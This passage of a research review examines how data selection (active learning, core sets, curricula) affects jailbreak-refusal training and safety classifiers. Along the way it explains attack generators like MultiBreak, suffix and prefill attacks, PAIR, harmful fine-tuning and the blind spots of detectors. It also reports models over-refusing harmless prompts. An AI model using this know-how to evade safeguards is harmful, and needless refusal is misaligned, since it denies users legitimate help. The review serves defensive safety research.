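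To test this mixture, they ran three rounds with it and three with purely random selection. Both runs began with 6,000 labelled public examples, and each round added about 2,000 texts from a pool of 500,000. About 40% of the texts the mixture selected were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The increase ranged from 10 times for sexual content involving minors to 22 times for hateful threats. The last figure is based on very few examples, because only 0.03% of the random texts, about two in 6,000, contained hateful threats. The classifier also improved more with the mixture than with random selection in all eight categories.

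The experiment tested the three methods only together, so it is unclear how much of this came from uncertainty sampling. The score threshold directly selects text that is likely to be harmful, and may well have found most of the harmful text. The validation texts came from the same traffic as the training data, so they were the equivalent of held-out prompts. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier was weak on typos and adversarial inputs, which suggests that even a fairly simple unseen variant could get past it.

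The gain would probably be much smaller in refusal training, because useful examples are much less rare in a pool of jailbreaks. In Gupta and colleagues' pool, 48% of the prompts drew at least one harmful answer from the 8B model, so even a perfect filter would find only about twice as many such prompts as random selection. Active learning looks more useful earlier, for finding jailbreaks in ordinary user traffic. OpenAI's classifier is separate from the chat model, so its improvement is not evidence that a chat model trained on the same texts would refuse more attacks.

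### MultiBreak and the search for stronger attacks

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, apply active learning to writing attacks. Their attack generators are fine-tuned language models that turn a harmful request into the user's side of a conversation of two to six turns. Four open-weight chat models respond, and judges decide whether the responses are harmful. Let $a$ be the share of model–judge pairs with a harmful verdict, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of those verdicts, and $f$ the similarity in meaning between the conversation and the original request. The acquisition rule is

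$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{keep} & \text{if } a \ge 0.75 \text{ and } f \ge 0.5 \\ \text{rewrite} & \text{if } \sigma \ge 0.2,\ a < 0.75 \text{ and } f \ge 0.5 \\ \text{discard} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Song and colleagues measure uncertainty with $\sigma$. Another language model rewrites the uncertain conversations, and they add a rewritten version to the training data only if its own success rate reaches 0.75. So the generators train on attacks that work reliably, some of which are rewrites of uncertain ones.

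The uncertainty threshold does almost nothing here. Each verdict is either 0 or 1, so the success rate fixes the standard deviation:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{a(1-a)}$$

With four models and two judges, a single harmful verdict out of eight gives $a = 0.125$ and $\sigma = 0.33$, well above the threshold. Among conversations that stay close to the original request, the rule selects by success rate, keeping those that work at least 75% of the time, rewriting those that work less often, and discarding those that never work. *Automated Progressive Red Teaming* (2024) used active learning to train an attack generator and also favoured successful attacks, especially those that hid their intent.

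MultiBreak grew from 2,201 seed conversations to 10,389, covering 2,665 distinct harmful requests in 26 categories. Song and colleagues argue that active learning needs fewer labelled examples than simpler methods. The seed conversations had an ASR of 10.77% against Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning of a generator raised ASR to 25%, and the full loop passed 50% within five rounds. But they measured the 50% against a Qwen2.5 model and did not run a version of the loop that retrained on randomly chosen attacks, so some of the rise may come from the change of target model or the extra rounds of training.

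They also claim that selecting by uncertainty "naturally prioritizes novel attack strategies over redundant ones." Their main evidence is a diversity score of 0.942, where 1 means an even spread across categories. The best earlier multi-turn set scored 0.843. However, the categories are topics of harm, such as phishing or weapons, rather than attack strategies. The loop also encourages variety in topics through a separate rule, which removes a request from the pool once an attack on it succeeds.

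Techniques are much less varied. Multi-turn escalation and role-play account for 91% of the conversations, and only 34 conversations use obfuscation or encoding. The same formula gives a score of about 0.51 for the seven groups of techniques. A multi-turn collection will naturally contain a lot of escalation, but these numbers are no evidence that the loop favoured new techniques. The mix of topics also shifted, with high-risk advice, such as unlicensed medical or financial guidance, growing from 8% of the requests to 25% of the final set, while fraud fell from 20% to 9%. Song and colleagues attribute the shift to how hard each category is to jailbreak, and a rule that keeps whatever works would have that effect.

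Song and colleagues didn't train a target model on MultiBreak, but they tested two existing defences against it, which cut the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 62.1% to 18.1% and 24.0%. A model trained on the set would see many examples of gradual escalation and hardly any of encoded text. A stronger set of attacks doesn't show whether learning to refuse escalation would also help the model refuse encoded text, which is what matters for robustness to unseen attack families.

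### Duplicates, noisy labels and confident errors

Uncertainty sampling has well-known weaknesses, and most practical systems combine it with something else.

Near-duplicates are the simplest problem. If a classifier gives a probability of 0.5 to one copy of a role-play template, it will give roughly the same to the other two hundred, and a batch chosen by score alone may include them all. Google's developers used a method called Cluster-Margin to avoid this when building the moderation model described in *ShieldGemma* (2024). They grouped about 134,000 mostly synthetic examples by similarity, picked those with probabilities closest to 0.5, and took examples from each group in turn. They sent 15,000 for labelling and trained on 10,500 of them. The 9-billion-parameter version beat the first Llama Guard, which had a similar amount of training data, by 10.8% on two outside benchmarks. The two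 models also differ in base model and labelling policy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

Better evidence for combining uncertainty with diversity comes from image classification. *GIST* (2024) compared margin sampling alone with a method that uses the same margin scores but also spreads out the chosen images. The combined method gave higher accuracy at every training-set size tested. *OnceSelect* (2026) also combines uncertainty with diversity, for models that handle both images and text. To choose 15% of a dataset, it narrows the pool to the 30% with the lowest confidence, then picks a varied subset within each cluster.

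Label noise is harder to deal with. People often disagree about the examples nearest the boundary, so the method spends its budget where labels are least reliable. ShieldGemma's labels came from a majority vote of three raters. Markov and colleagues regularly split their training data in two, trained a model on each half and checked each half's labels with the model trained on the other. They audited a sample of the disagreements and relabelled all the disagreements if more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method from Google Ads for detecting unsafe advertisements. According to a blog summary by joejoe1313 (2025), a language model cheaply labels the whole pool, clustering finds where safe and unsafe labels overlap, and human experts label only those cases.

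In refusal training, the noise mostly comes from automated judges. MultiBreak's $\sigma$ combines disagreement between judges with real differences between the attacked models, so an attack can look uncertain only because the judges disagree. On the finished set, Llama Guard marked 83.3% of the attacks on a small DeepSeek model as successful, while GPT-4o-mini marked 26.6%.

Uncertainty sampling's most serious weakness for unseen families is that it misses confident errors. A detector not trained on encoded text may label it safe with 99% confidence, and then nobody checks it. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs. Several made most of their predictions with 90–100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified.

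A model can also be underconfident. On a set of jailbreaks, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8%, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 34.9 points. An F1 that high means at least 86% of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence can explain at most 14 points of the gap. The rest must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. Uncertainty sampling would select those prompts for labeling even though the model already classifies them correctly.

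One remedy is to label some examples regardless of their score. Markov and colleagues did this through random selection, and ShieldGemma's developers kept 10% of the high-confidence examples. Some recent guard systems use a different signal. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates its guard on inputs that lie far from the training data, regardless of the guard's confidence. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) adds the attacks it missed to its knowledge bases and reached an average detection rate of 80% after 90 adversarial prompts. *DARWIN* (2026) keeps training its guard on the output of an attack generator that also keeps changing, and the guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks.

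### A jailbreak detector retrained on its uncertain cases

No published study appears to have used active learning to train a chat model's refusals and then tested the model on unseen attack families. In the closest work, *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied a separate detector. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from ten months of 2023, trained the 3-billion-parameter detector on the first month, and then retrained it every week on the prompts that had arrived since, using its own verdicts as labels. To save computation, they also tried retraining it on only the prompts it was least certain about.

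| Data used for weekly retraining | Jailbreaks caught, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 99.8% |
| Most uncertain 50% | 97.8% |
| Most uncertain 25% | 97.8% |
| Most uncertain 10% | 96.8% |
| No retraining | 98.0% |

Retraining on uncertain prompts was no better than leaving the detector alone. Piet and colleagues conclude that the detector needs the confident examples to avoid being poisoned by its own mistakes. This is plausible, since its labels are least reliable where it is unsure. Ordinary active learning would get human labels for those prompts and might do much better. The experiment also has no comparison with a random half of the data, so part of the loss may come from having less data. Each uncertain-only figure comes from a single run, and the result without retraining has a margin of error of two points.

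These tests used later prompts from the same sources, a mixture of held-out prompts and unseen variants. Piet and colleagues also tried GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that add optimised suffixes to a request and were absent from the data. The detector retrained on all the data caught only 14% of the successful GCG attacks and 10% of the successful AutoDAN attacks. Piet and colleagues did not test the uncertain-only versions on these attacks.

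A second method caught 79% and 51%. It looks for prompts that have drawn a harmful answer, separates the jailbreak from the harmful request, and tries the jailbreak on ten other harmful requests to see whether it works again. It was less accurate than the detector on familiar jailbreaks, but it can catch a working jailbreak even when the technique is unfamiliar. Choosing refusal data by harmful rate has the same advantage, because the rate measures what the target model does.

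## Core sets and other selection for diversity

Scoring prompts one at a time doesn't account for overlap between them, so it can fill a training set with near-duplicates. Diversity methods evaluate the chosen set as a whole. Most compute an embedding for each prompt, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and then select prompts that are spread out in that space. The result is a core set, a small subset meant to represent the whole pool.

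### How the methods spread out their choices

Greedy k-center selection starts from any prompt and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything chosen so far. The aim is a small covering radius, which is the distance from the worst-covered prompt in the pool $P$ to its nearest neighbour in the chosen set $S$:

$$r(S) = \max_{x \in P}\ \min_{s \in S}\ d(x, s)$$

Suppose five prompts lie on a line, at A = 0, B = 1, C = 2, D = 7 and E = 10, and the budget is three. Starting from B, greedy selection first adds E, the farthest prompt, at a distance of 9. It then adds D, which is 3 from its nearest chosen prompt, while A and C are each only 1 away. The radius, which is the largest distance from any prompt to its nearest chosen one, falls from 9 to 3 to 1. Starting from A, greedy selection again adds E and then D, but C is left 2 away from A. The radius is then twice the best possible, which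 is the worst greedy selection can do. A random choice of three would be A, B and C one time in ten, with a radius of 8.

The method picks D and E because they are far from the rest. A jailbreak might be far from the rest because it belongs to a rare family or because it is garbled text that no attacker would send, and the method can't distinguish these cases by distance alone.

Similarity-threshold filtering is simpler. The developer goes through the pool in some order and keeps a prompt only if it is farther than a set threshold from every prompt already kept. With a threshold of 2.5 and alphabetical order, the filter keeps A, D and E. Every discarded prompt lies within the threshold of a kept one, so the developer fixes the covering radius and lets the number of prompts vary, while k-center does the reverse. If the developer sorts the pool from highest to lowest harmful rate before filtering,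 the filter tends to keep the hardest prompt in each clump. A cruder version compares overlapping text instead of embeddings. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* describes using this version to remove duplicates from its collection of harmful requests.

A determinantal point process (DPP) assigns a probability to every possible subset $C$ of the pool:

$$\mathbb{P}(C) = \frac{\det(L_C)}{\det(I + L)}$$

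Here $L$ is a table of similarities between all pairs of prompts, $L_C$ is the part of it that covers the chosen prompts, and $I$ is the identity matrix. For a pool of just two prompts with similarity $s$, where each has similarity 1 to itself, the determinant for choosing both is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

and the denominator is $4 - s^2$. If the prompts have nothing in common, the chance of choosing both is 25%. It falls to 20% at a similarity of 0.5 and to 6% at 0.9, and identical prompts never appear together.

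For larger sets, the determinant measures the volume that the embeddings span. A prompt whose embedding is a linear combination of those already chosen adds no volume, even if it isn't especially close to any one of them. K-center would miss this redundancy because it uses only the distance to the nearest chosen prompt. Finding the most probable subset takes too much computation for large pools, so in practice a greedy search repeatedly adds the prompt that raises the determinant most.

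### Core sets for images and for ordinary instructions

Core sets were used earlier in adversarial training for image models, which is slow mainly because it computes a new attack on every training image at every pass. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, cite an earlier method that chose a subset whose combined gradient matched that of the full set. They select images without using labels, looking for those that, once trained on, most reduce the gap between the model's representations of a clean image and its attacked version. Training ran about four times faster, and the models were more robust than those trained on random subsets. The test images came from new datasets, but the attacks were still small changes to pixels, as in training, so the test had no equivalent of an unseen jailbreak family. The method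 also chooses images and then generates new attacks on them, whereas a jailbreak pool already consists of attacks.

More recent work has applied core sets to language models, mostly to improve general ability. *MADS* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records which neurons respond strongly to each instruction, then chooses instructions until the set covers every common pattern of activity. Across four models, training on the 15% of a 52,000-example dataset chosen this way beat training on all of it by 2.5% on average. The tests covered ordinary tasks and did not measure safety.

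### A comparison with random choice

The fullest comparison of core sets with random choice in a safety setting concerns toxic text. Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, trained four models of 0.8 to 2.8 billion parameters to produce less of it, using half of an existing detoxification dataset each time. They compared these ways of picking the half:

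- random selection
- greedy k-center
- GraNd, which takes the examples with the largest loss gradients, a measure of hardness
- CCS, which sorts examples by difficulty and draws equally from each band
- SAPS, their own method, which clusters the embeddings and takes the examples farthest from each cluster's centre
- a "soft" version of SAPS, which forms the same clusters and then draws at random within them

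They tested each rule with five training methods: continued training on non-toxic text, the same training applied only to the layers most responsible for toxicity, each of those two with an added penalty for drifting from the original model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. An automated classifier scored the models' continuations of 50 prompts known to provoke toxic text. The table shows, for each rule, how many of the five methods left less toxicity than they did with random selection.

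| Selection rule | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo | Pythia | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-center | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| GraNd | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| CCS | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| SAPS | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Soft SAPS | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

K-center lost to random selection more often than it won, and never won on Pythia, the largest model. Li and Wang conclude that SAPS gives the best balance of detoxification, general ability and cost. SAPS has the best record here, with 13 wins in 20 comparisons, but if each comparison were a coin flip, it would win at least 13 about 13% of the time.

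The individual results are also very noisy. For GPT-2 XL with continued training, toxicity was 10.8% with k-center and 26.9% with random selection, but when the drift penalty was added, k-center did worse, at 36.2% against 23.2%. Soft SAPS is a useful check on the noise. If it draws the same share from each cluster, as the standard version does, it is almost the same as random selection, and it beat random selection in 10 of the 20 cases. Yet the two differed by 11 points for GPT-2 XL with continued training.

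The results also vary oddly with the budget. With the drift penalty, training GPT-2 XL on the half of the data that SAPS chose gave 132% of the full-data improvement, but training it on the 90% that SAPS chose gave only 50%. Leaving out a tenth of the examples shouldn't make that much difference, so some of this variation presumably comes from the training runs and the small test.

The DPO results are steadier, and DPO is the method closest to refusal training. On Pythia, toxicity was between 19.0% and 19.8% for every way of choosing half the data, and 12.2% with all of it. Dropping half the examples therefore raised toxicity by about seven points, while the choice of which half to drop changed it by less than one point.

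That may be partly because a random half of a large, repetitive pool already contains a close match for nearly every example left out, so a core set has little to add. A developer choosing only 1% of a pool has more reason to worry about missing some kinds of examples.

Selection time also matters. Random selection took a tenth of a second, SAPS at most about ten seconds, and k-center up to three and a half minutes. In one case, CCS took more than 3.6 hours to choose the examples, about three times as long as training on the full dataset.

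The study is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because its models had no safety training to bypass, its prompts weren't disguised requests, and it didn't hold out any attack family. Still, it suggests that a developer should not assume k-center selection beats random selection.

### Smaller budgets and balanced topics

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, selected much smaller shares of a pool. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can erode a model's safety, and developers often mix in safety examples to prevent this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples plus between 50 and 1,000 from a pool of 2,483 safety examples. They chose the safety examples at random, in equal numbers from each category of harm, or by closeness to the centre of each category in embedding space. The attack success rates below are for disguised harmful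 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public benchmark.

| Safety examples added | Random | Equal numbers per category | Closest to category centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% ± 2.5 | 49.5% ± 1.8 | 48.1% |
| 100 | 38.7% ± 3.3 | 37.1% ± 4.5 | 28.6% |
| 150 | 27.4% ± 3.7 | 23.4% ± 1.1 | 23.9% |
| 250 | 14.4% ± 2.1 | 13.3% ± 1.9 | 14.6% |
| 500 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 8.4% ± 0.6 | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% ± 0.9 | 6.4% ± 0.6 | 8.7% |

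Balancing the categories helped most at 150 examples, but even there the margins of error overlap slightly. Going from 150 to 250 random examples cut ASR by 13 points, far more than balancing did.

Typical examples did well at a budget of 100, about 4% of the pool, and badly at 500 and 1,000. In the toxicity experiments, which used half the pool, atypical examples from the edges of clusters did better on the smaller models. Perhaps a small set should cover the common cases first, while a large one has room for unusual ones. But the tasks and models differ too much for confidence in this explanation, and each figure for typical examples comes from a single selection.

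The safety examples were plain harmful instructions, so they probably included none of the jailbreak techniques in the test. Refusal still generalized to these techniques as the number of safety examples grew. However, the categories are topics of harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether balancing examples across jailbreak techniques would help.

### SPARD and the trade-off with relevance

Examples chosen for diversity may often have little to do with the attacks a model will face. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a DPP to balance diversity and relevance. It addresses harmful fine-tuning, where a customer of a fine-tuning service slips harmful requests with harmful answers into the training data. The provider responds by also training on some safe examples, and must choose which ones to use.

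SPARD gives each safe example $i$ a relevance score $q_i$, its highest similarity to anything in the customer's data. The score goes into the DPP's similarity table:

$$\hat{L}_{ij} = (q_i q_j)^{\beta} L_{ij}$$

The determinant for two examples then becomes $(q_1 q_2)^{2\beta}(1 - s^2)$, so a pair scores well if both examples are relevant and they differ from each other. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 4. If one pair has relevance 0.95 each and similarity 0.9, and a second has relevance 0.90 each and similarity 0.5, the second pair would be about four times as likely without the relevance scores, but is only about 1.7 times as likely with them. The exponent is there to spread out the relevance scores, because most of them are close to the top of the range, with 69% above 0.9 in one test.

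The main test fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems plus harmful examples equal to 10% of the original data. The safe examples amounted to 3% of the fine-tuning data. All three rows use the same training procedure, which corrects the model whenever its loss on the safe examples rises above a limit.

| How the safe examples were chosen | Average ASR | Mathematics accuracy |
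|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.85% | 85.06% |
| Most relevant | 16.51% | 85.69% |
| Relevant and varied (DPP) | 9.45% | 85.77% |

Choosing examples for relevance alone was slightly worse than choosing them at random, and did better on only one of the four attack datasets. The DPP had the lowest ASR on all four. The most relevant examples were probably very similar to one another, because 69% of the scores were so high. In a separate test, ASR fell from 68.8% to 11.4% as the safe examples became more similar to the customer's data, then rose to 16.6% when they became nearly identical to it.

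The relevance score doesn't carry over to unseen jailbreak families. The provider here can measure similarity to the attack itself because it holds the customer's data, including the harmful examples, but a developer training against future jailbreaks has no such data. The warning about redundancy carries over better, since a pool of jailbreaks is likely to have at least as many near-copies.

The test is also close to training, because the held-out test prompts came from the same four collections as the safe examples and the harmful fine-tuning examples. The table doesn't show over-refusal. Still, the six-point gain is larger than any Gupta and colleagues got from choosing hard jailbreaks, and accuracy on the mathematics task didn't fall.

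### Whether refusal spreads to nearby prompts

A small covering radius is useful only if training on one prompt also changes the model's behaviour on its neighbours. Suppose the loss $\ell$ can't change faster than some constant $\lambda$ times the distance between two prompts. If training brings the loss on every chosen prompt down to nearly zero, then for every prompt $x$ in the pool

$$\ell(x) \le \lambda\, r(S)$$

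approximately. For jailbreaks, $\lambda$ might be very large. The past-tense failures that Hu and colleagues describe suggest that a small change in wording can be enough. The bound also covers only the pool. An attack from an unseen family can lie at any distance from it, and a smaller radius inside the pool says nothing about that distance.

*On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, a seminar talk by Wang (2026), describes a direct test of the assumption. Wang took 47 prompts with many close neighbours from WildJailbreak's pool of more than 80,000 and fine-tuned three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on selected prompts from the collection. Wang evaluated them on 2,999 prompts at varied distances, measured in each model's own dimension-reduced embeddings. The slides give no results in words, and no paper on the experiment seems to have appeared yet.

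If refusal of jailbreaks fades steadily with distance from the training examples, that would be a good reason to minimise the covering radius. If it rises about equally at all distances, spreading out the training set would gain little. The experiment would also need harmless prompts at the same distances, because a model that refuses everything near a training example has learned to over-refuse. Even the farthest prompts apparently come from WildJailbreak, so the experiment would test generalisation to held-out prompts and variants better than to unseen families.

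Until there are results, the best evidence is SPARD's similarity test, which is indirect. Safe examples closer to the customer's data protected the model better, up to a point. But the examples came from two collections, so some of the apparent effect of distance could be due to differences between the collections.

### Topic against technique

Every jailbreak has a topic, such as phishing, and a technique, such as role-play. An embedding encodes both together, but the technique matters more for robustness to unseen families.

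Suppose a pool has four prompts: phishing in role-play, phishing in encoded text, weapons in role-play and weapons in encoded text. The budget is two, and k-center starts with phishing in role-play. If distance depends almost entirely on topic, both weapons prompts are about equally far away, so the choice between them is nearly arbitrary and the core set could easily be all role-play. If distance depends on technique, the second prompt will be in encoded text, and the model will train on both techniques.

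The evidence is mixed on whether embeddings group attacks by topic or by technique. When Bai and colleagues compared 1,000 instructions from each of five domains, those from the same domain shared many more activation patterns than those from different domains. That suggests a model's internals group ordinary instructions by subject. But *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a defence that searches a database for safety examples resembling an incoming attack, and reports that the search can find examples of the same attack type. Many jailbreaks wrap a short request in a long template, so most of the embedded text may come from the technique. A short request in the past tense has no such wrapper, so its embedding would probably reflect its topic.

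Researchers who build attack generators have had the same problem measuring variety. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports two diversity scores, one from the full embeddings and one from embeddings projected to isolate style. Rewarding a generator for one kind of diversity improved that score more than rewarding it for the other did, so the two aren't interchangeable. *CoFiBreak* (2026) erases the harmful intent from prompts before measuring their diversity.

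A developer could build a core set in the same way, by removing the harmful request from each jailbreak and embedding what remains. Piet and colleagues separate the two parts to detect jailbreaks, but none of the selection experiments above does this. Pham and colleagues balanced categories of harm, and SPARD used the average of the model's final-layer activations over the whole text. Work on generated data often focuses on topics too. For example, *Data Advisor* (2024) steers a generator towards missing kinds of harm. On one benchmark, this raised the share of safe answers to plain harmful questions by 10.1 points compared with unsteered generation.

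If the families are already labelled, the developer can skip embeddings and take some prompts from each family. This guarantees coverage of the known families, but the labels have to describe techniques, because prompts on varied topics can still use similar techniques, as Song and colleagues' collection showed.

### Varying the number of techniques

The most direct test of whether variety of technique matters is to vary the number of techniques while keeping the amount of data fixed. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* comes closest to this. The researchers trained two Llama and two Qwen models on jailbreaks in 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 attack styles, and separately on 1, 2, 4 or 6 topics, at several dataset sizes. They tested the models on styles and topics absent from training.

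More variety lowered ASR in some cases, though not significantly, and the number of examples mattered more. This contradicts some earlier work and is surprising if the mismatched generalisation hypothesis is right, since a model trained on one technique should then remain vulnerable to others.

The choice of test attacks may explain part of it. The training styles included DeepInception, which nests a request inside layers of fiction, and two attacks from the ReNeLLM set. The test included DAN, a role-play jailbreak, and a third ReNeLLM attack. Some of the "unseen" styles were therefore closer to new variants of the training styles, and even a single training style might have been fairly similar to the test attacks. The test styles were also all templates in ordinary language. None used encoded text, optimised suffixes or gradual steering over several turns, against which a narrow training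 set would be more likely to fail.

In the same study, ASR varied much more between attack styles than between topics of harm, which suggests that style deserves more attention than topic. The styles that remained hardest differed between models, even within one family, so a core set weighted towards one model's weak points may not suit another.

Relying on volume instead of variety can also make models refuse harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct refused over 20% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench after training on nearly 4,000 examples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 35%, and 70% of the hardest prompts, after training on 50,000 examples that combined extra requests with the same training templates. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's refusal rate stayed stable even after 100,000 examples. The researchers left harmless data out of the training sets because including it raised ASR, and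 its absence may have made over-refusal worse.

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a jailbreak detector trained only on GCG, the optimised-suffix attack, could also recognise an adaptive attack from the same group. Training on PAIR, in which one language model rewrites requests to get past another, was enough to detect attacks based on persuasion. The detector could therefore learn to recognise other attacks in a group from one example, but it still needed an example from each group. Refusal training may not follow the same pattern, because a detector only has to label a prompt. If it does, a developer would do better to add one attack from a missing group than many more from a group already in the pool.

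## Ordering training examples from easy to hard

Training on the same prompts in a different order can produce a different model. A curriculum usually runs from easy to hard, in the hope that a model learns difficult cases better once it can handle simple ones. Kumar, Smith and Yadav tested this idea for refusal training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026). Their best method cut harmful answers by more than half, though order alone accounted for less than a third of that drop. The method also helped against attacks absent from training.

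### How Staged-Competence works

Kumar and colleagues call their method Staged-Competence. It trains with DPO on pairs of answers to each prompt $x$, a safe one $y^+$ and an unsafe one $y^-$. The loss compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \Delta = \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$$

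Here $\Delta_\theta$ is how strongly the model being trained prefers the safe answer, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss discourages drift from the reference model.

To rank the examples, the researchers send each prompt to the untrained model once. They compute embeddings of its answer $\hat{y}$, the safe answer and the unsafe answer, and take the difference between two similarities:

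$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-})$$

The preference alignment margin is the similarity of the model's answer to the safe answer minus its similarity to the unsafe one. Training starts with the highest margins, so the "easy" examples are those the model already answers roughly as it should. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the safe answer and 0.4 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the example comes early. If the similarities are 0.3 and 0.8, the margin is −0.5 and the example comes late.

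The margin takes much less compute than the harmful rate that Gupta and colleagues measured, since it needs only one answer per prompt instead of 64, and no judge. It is also cruder, because one sampled answer may be unrepresentative and a small text encoder may respond to shared subject matter as much as to whether an answer is safe.

The sorted examples then go into three equal buckets, and the model trains on the easiest bucket first. Within each bucket, every example has a difficulty between 0 and 1 according to its rank. At step $t$ of $T$, training batches come only from examples with a difficulty of at most

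$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1 - c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

where $c_0$ is 0.01. This schedule comes from earlier work on machine translation. A quarter of the way through a stage, $c = \sqrt{0.9999 \times 0.25 + 0.0001} \approx 0.50$, so the easiest half of the bucket is available. For the Llama model in the experiment, that is about 1,230 of 2,457 examples. The available share reaches 71% at the halfway point, and the hardest tenth joins only after 81% of the steps.

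After each stage, the current model becomes the reference model for the next. Kumar and colleagues took this step from Curri-DPO, an earlier curriculum for general helpfulness.

### Results on requests and attacks absent from training

The main experiment used "abliterated" versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, which are models with their built-in safety behaviour removed. Before training, they gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the requests in each test set.

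The training data came from two public collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the answers marked as better were themselves unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two answers. In HH-RLHF, 87% of the answers marked as worse were safe, because the labels reflected helpfulness. The researchers kept only the 10,931 pairs, out of 92,840, that had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

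They trained each model with three random seeds and tested it on three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI) and against five attacks. Compared with ordinary DPO on shuffled data, Staged-Competence lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 23.5% to 9.9% and the average attack success rate from 37.4% to 20.9%.

| Model | ASR over five attacks, ordinary DPO | ASR, Staged-Competence |
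|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 33.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 31.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 30.8% | 8.8% |

GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of a sample of 200, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers labeled safe. The true rates of harmful answers are therefore probably somewhat higher than reported for both methods.

The training prompts were ordinary harmful requests, so the five attacks count as unseen families. Three of them (GCG, BEAST and an adaptive random search) add optimised suffixes. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer and makes the model continue from there. PAIR rewrites the request over up to ten rounds. It is the least certain to be unseen, because the researchers filtered the training data by its answers and may have left a few disguised requests among the prompts.

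These tests are much farther from the training data than the held-out WildJailbreak prompts in the hardest-half experiment, but they still cover a fairly narrow range of techniques. BEAST and the random search look for suffixes that make an agreeable opening more likely, as GCG does, and prefilling supplies the opening directly. A model could resist all four by giving unsafe text a low probability throughout the answer, without getting any better at recognising a disguised request.

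Kumar and colleagues found evidence of that kind of resistance. Staged-Competence reduced the log-probability of the first 128 tokens of unsafe answers about three times as much as ordinary DPO did. Of the five attacks, only PAIR rephrases the request. The smallest gain was against PAIR on the Llama model, where the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other. The experiment did not test encoded text, gradual multi-turn steering or handwritten role-play.

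PAIR, BEAST and the random search also used only 40 harmful requests each, so one extra success raises ASR by 2.5 points in a single run. But all three attacks adapted to each trained model, so the result is stronger than one based only on reused suffixes.

The benefit extended to topics that were rare in training. The rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5% for categories of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training data, and from 16.5% to 4.4% for more common categories, a reduction of about three-quarters in both cases. This is good evidence that refusal spread across topics, but it doesn't show how well it would spread to other techniques.

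Over-refusal on XSTest stayed low: it rose from 0.1% to 0.3% on the Llama model, remained at zero on Qwen and fell from 1.6% to 1.1% on Yi. However, Kumar and colleagues did not test harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, where Gupta and colleagues found the largest rises in over-refusal. Staged-Competence lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

#### A larger dataset and models that already refuse

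The gain varied a lot between the two models when Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on BeaverTails, a collection about four times as large. Harmful answers fell from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen3-8B but only from 72.2% to 65.6% on LLaMA-3-8B. These were single runs, and the researchers suspect that the BeaverTails labels were noisier even after filtering.

They also trained the original releases of the three models, with their safety behaviour intact. These models had little room to improve on the plain harmful requests. The largest change was on SorryBench for the Llama model, from 6.7% with ordinary DPO to 3.8% with Staged-Competence, and most other changes were under one point.

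Kumar and colleagues say this confirms that the curriculum transfers to models with existing safety training. That claim seems too strong, because they didn't attack these models. Most developers have a model that already refuses plain requests and want it to refuse disguised ones too. It would be risky for them to assume that the large gains on abliterated models carry over.

### How much of the gain comes from order

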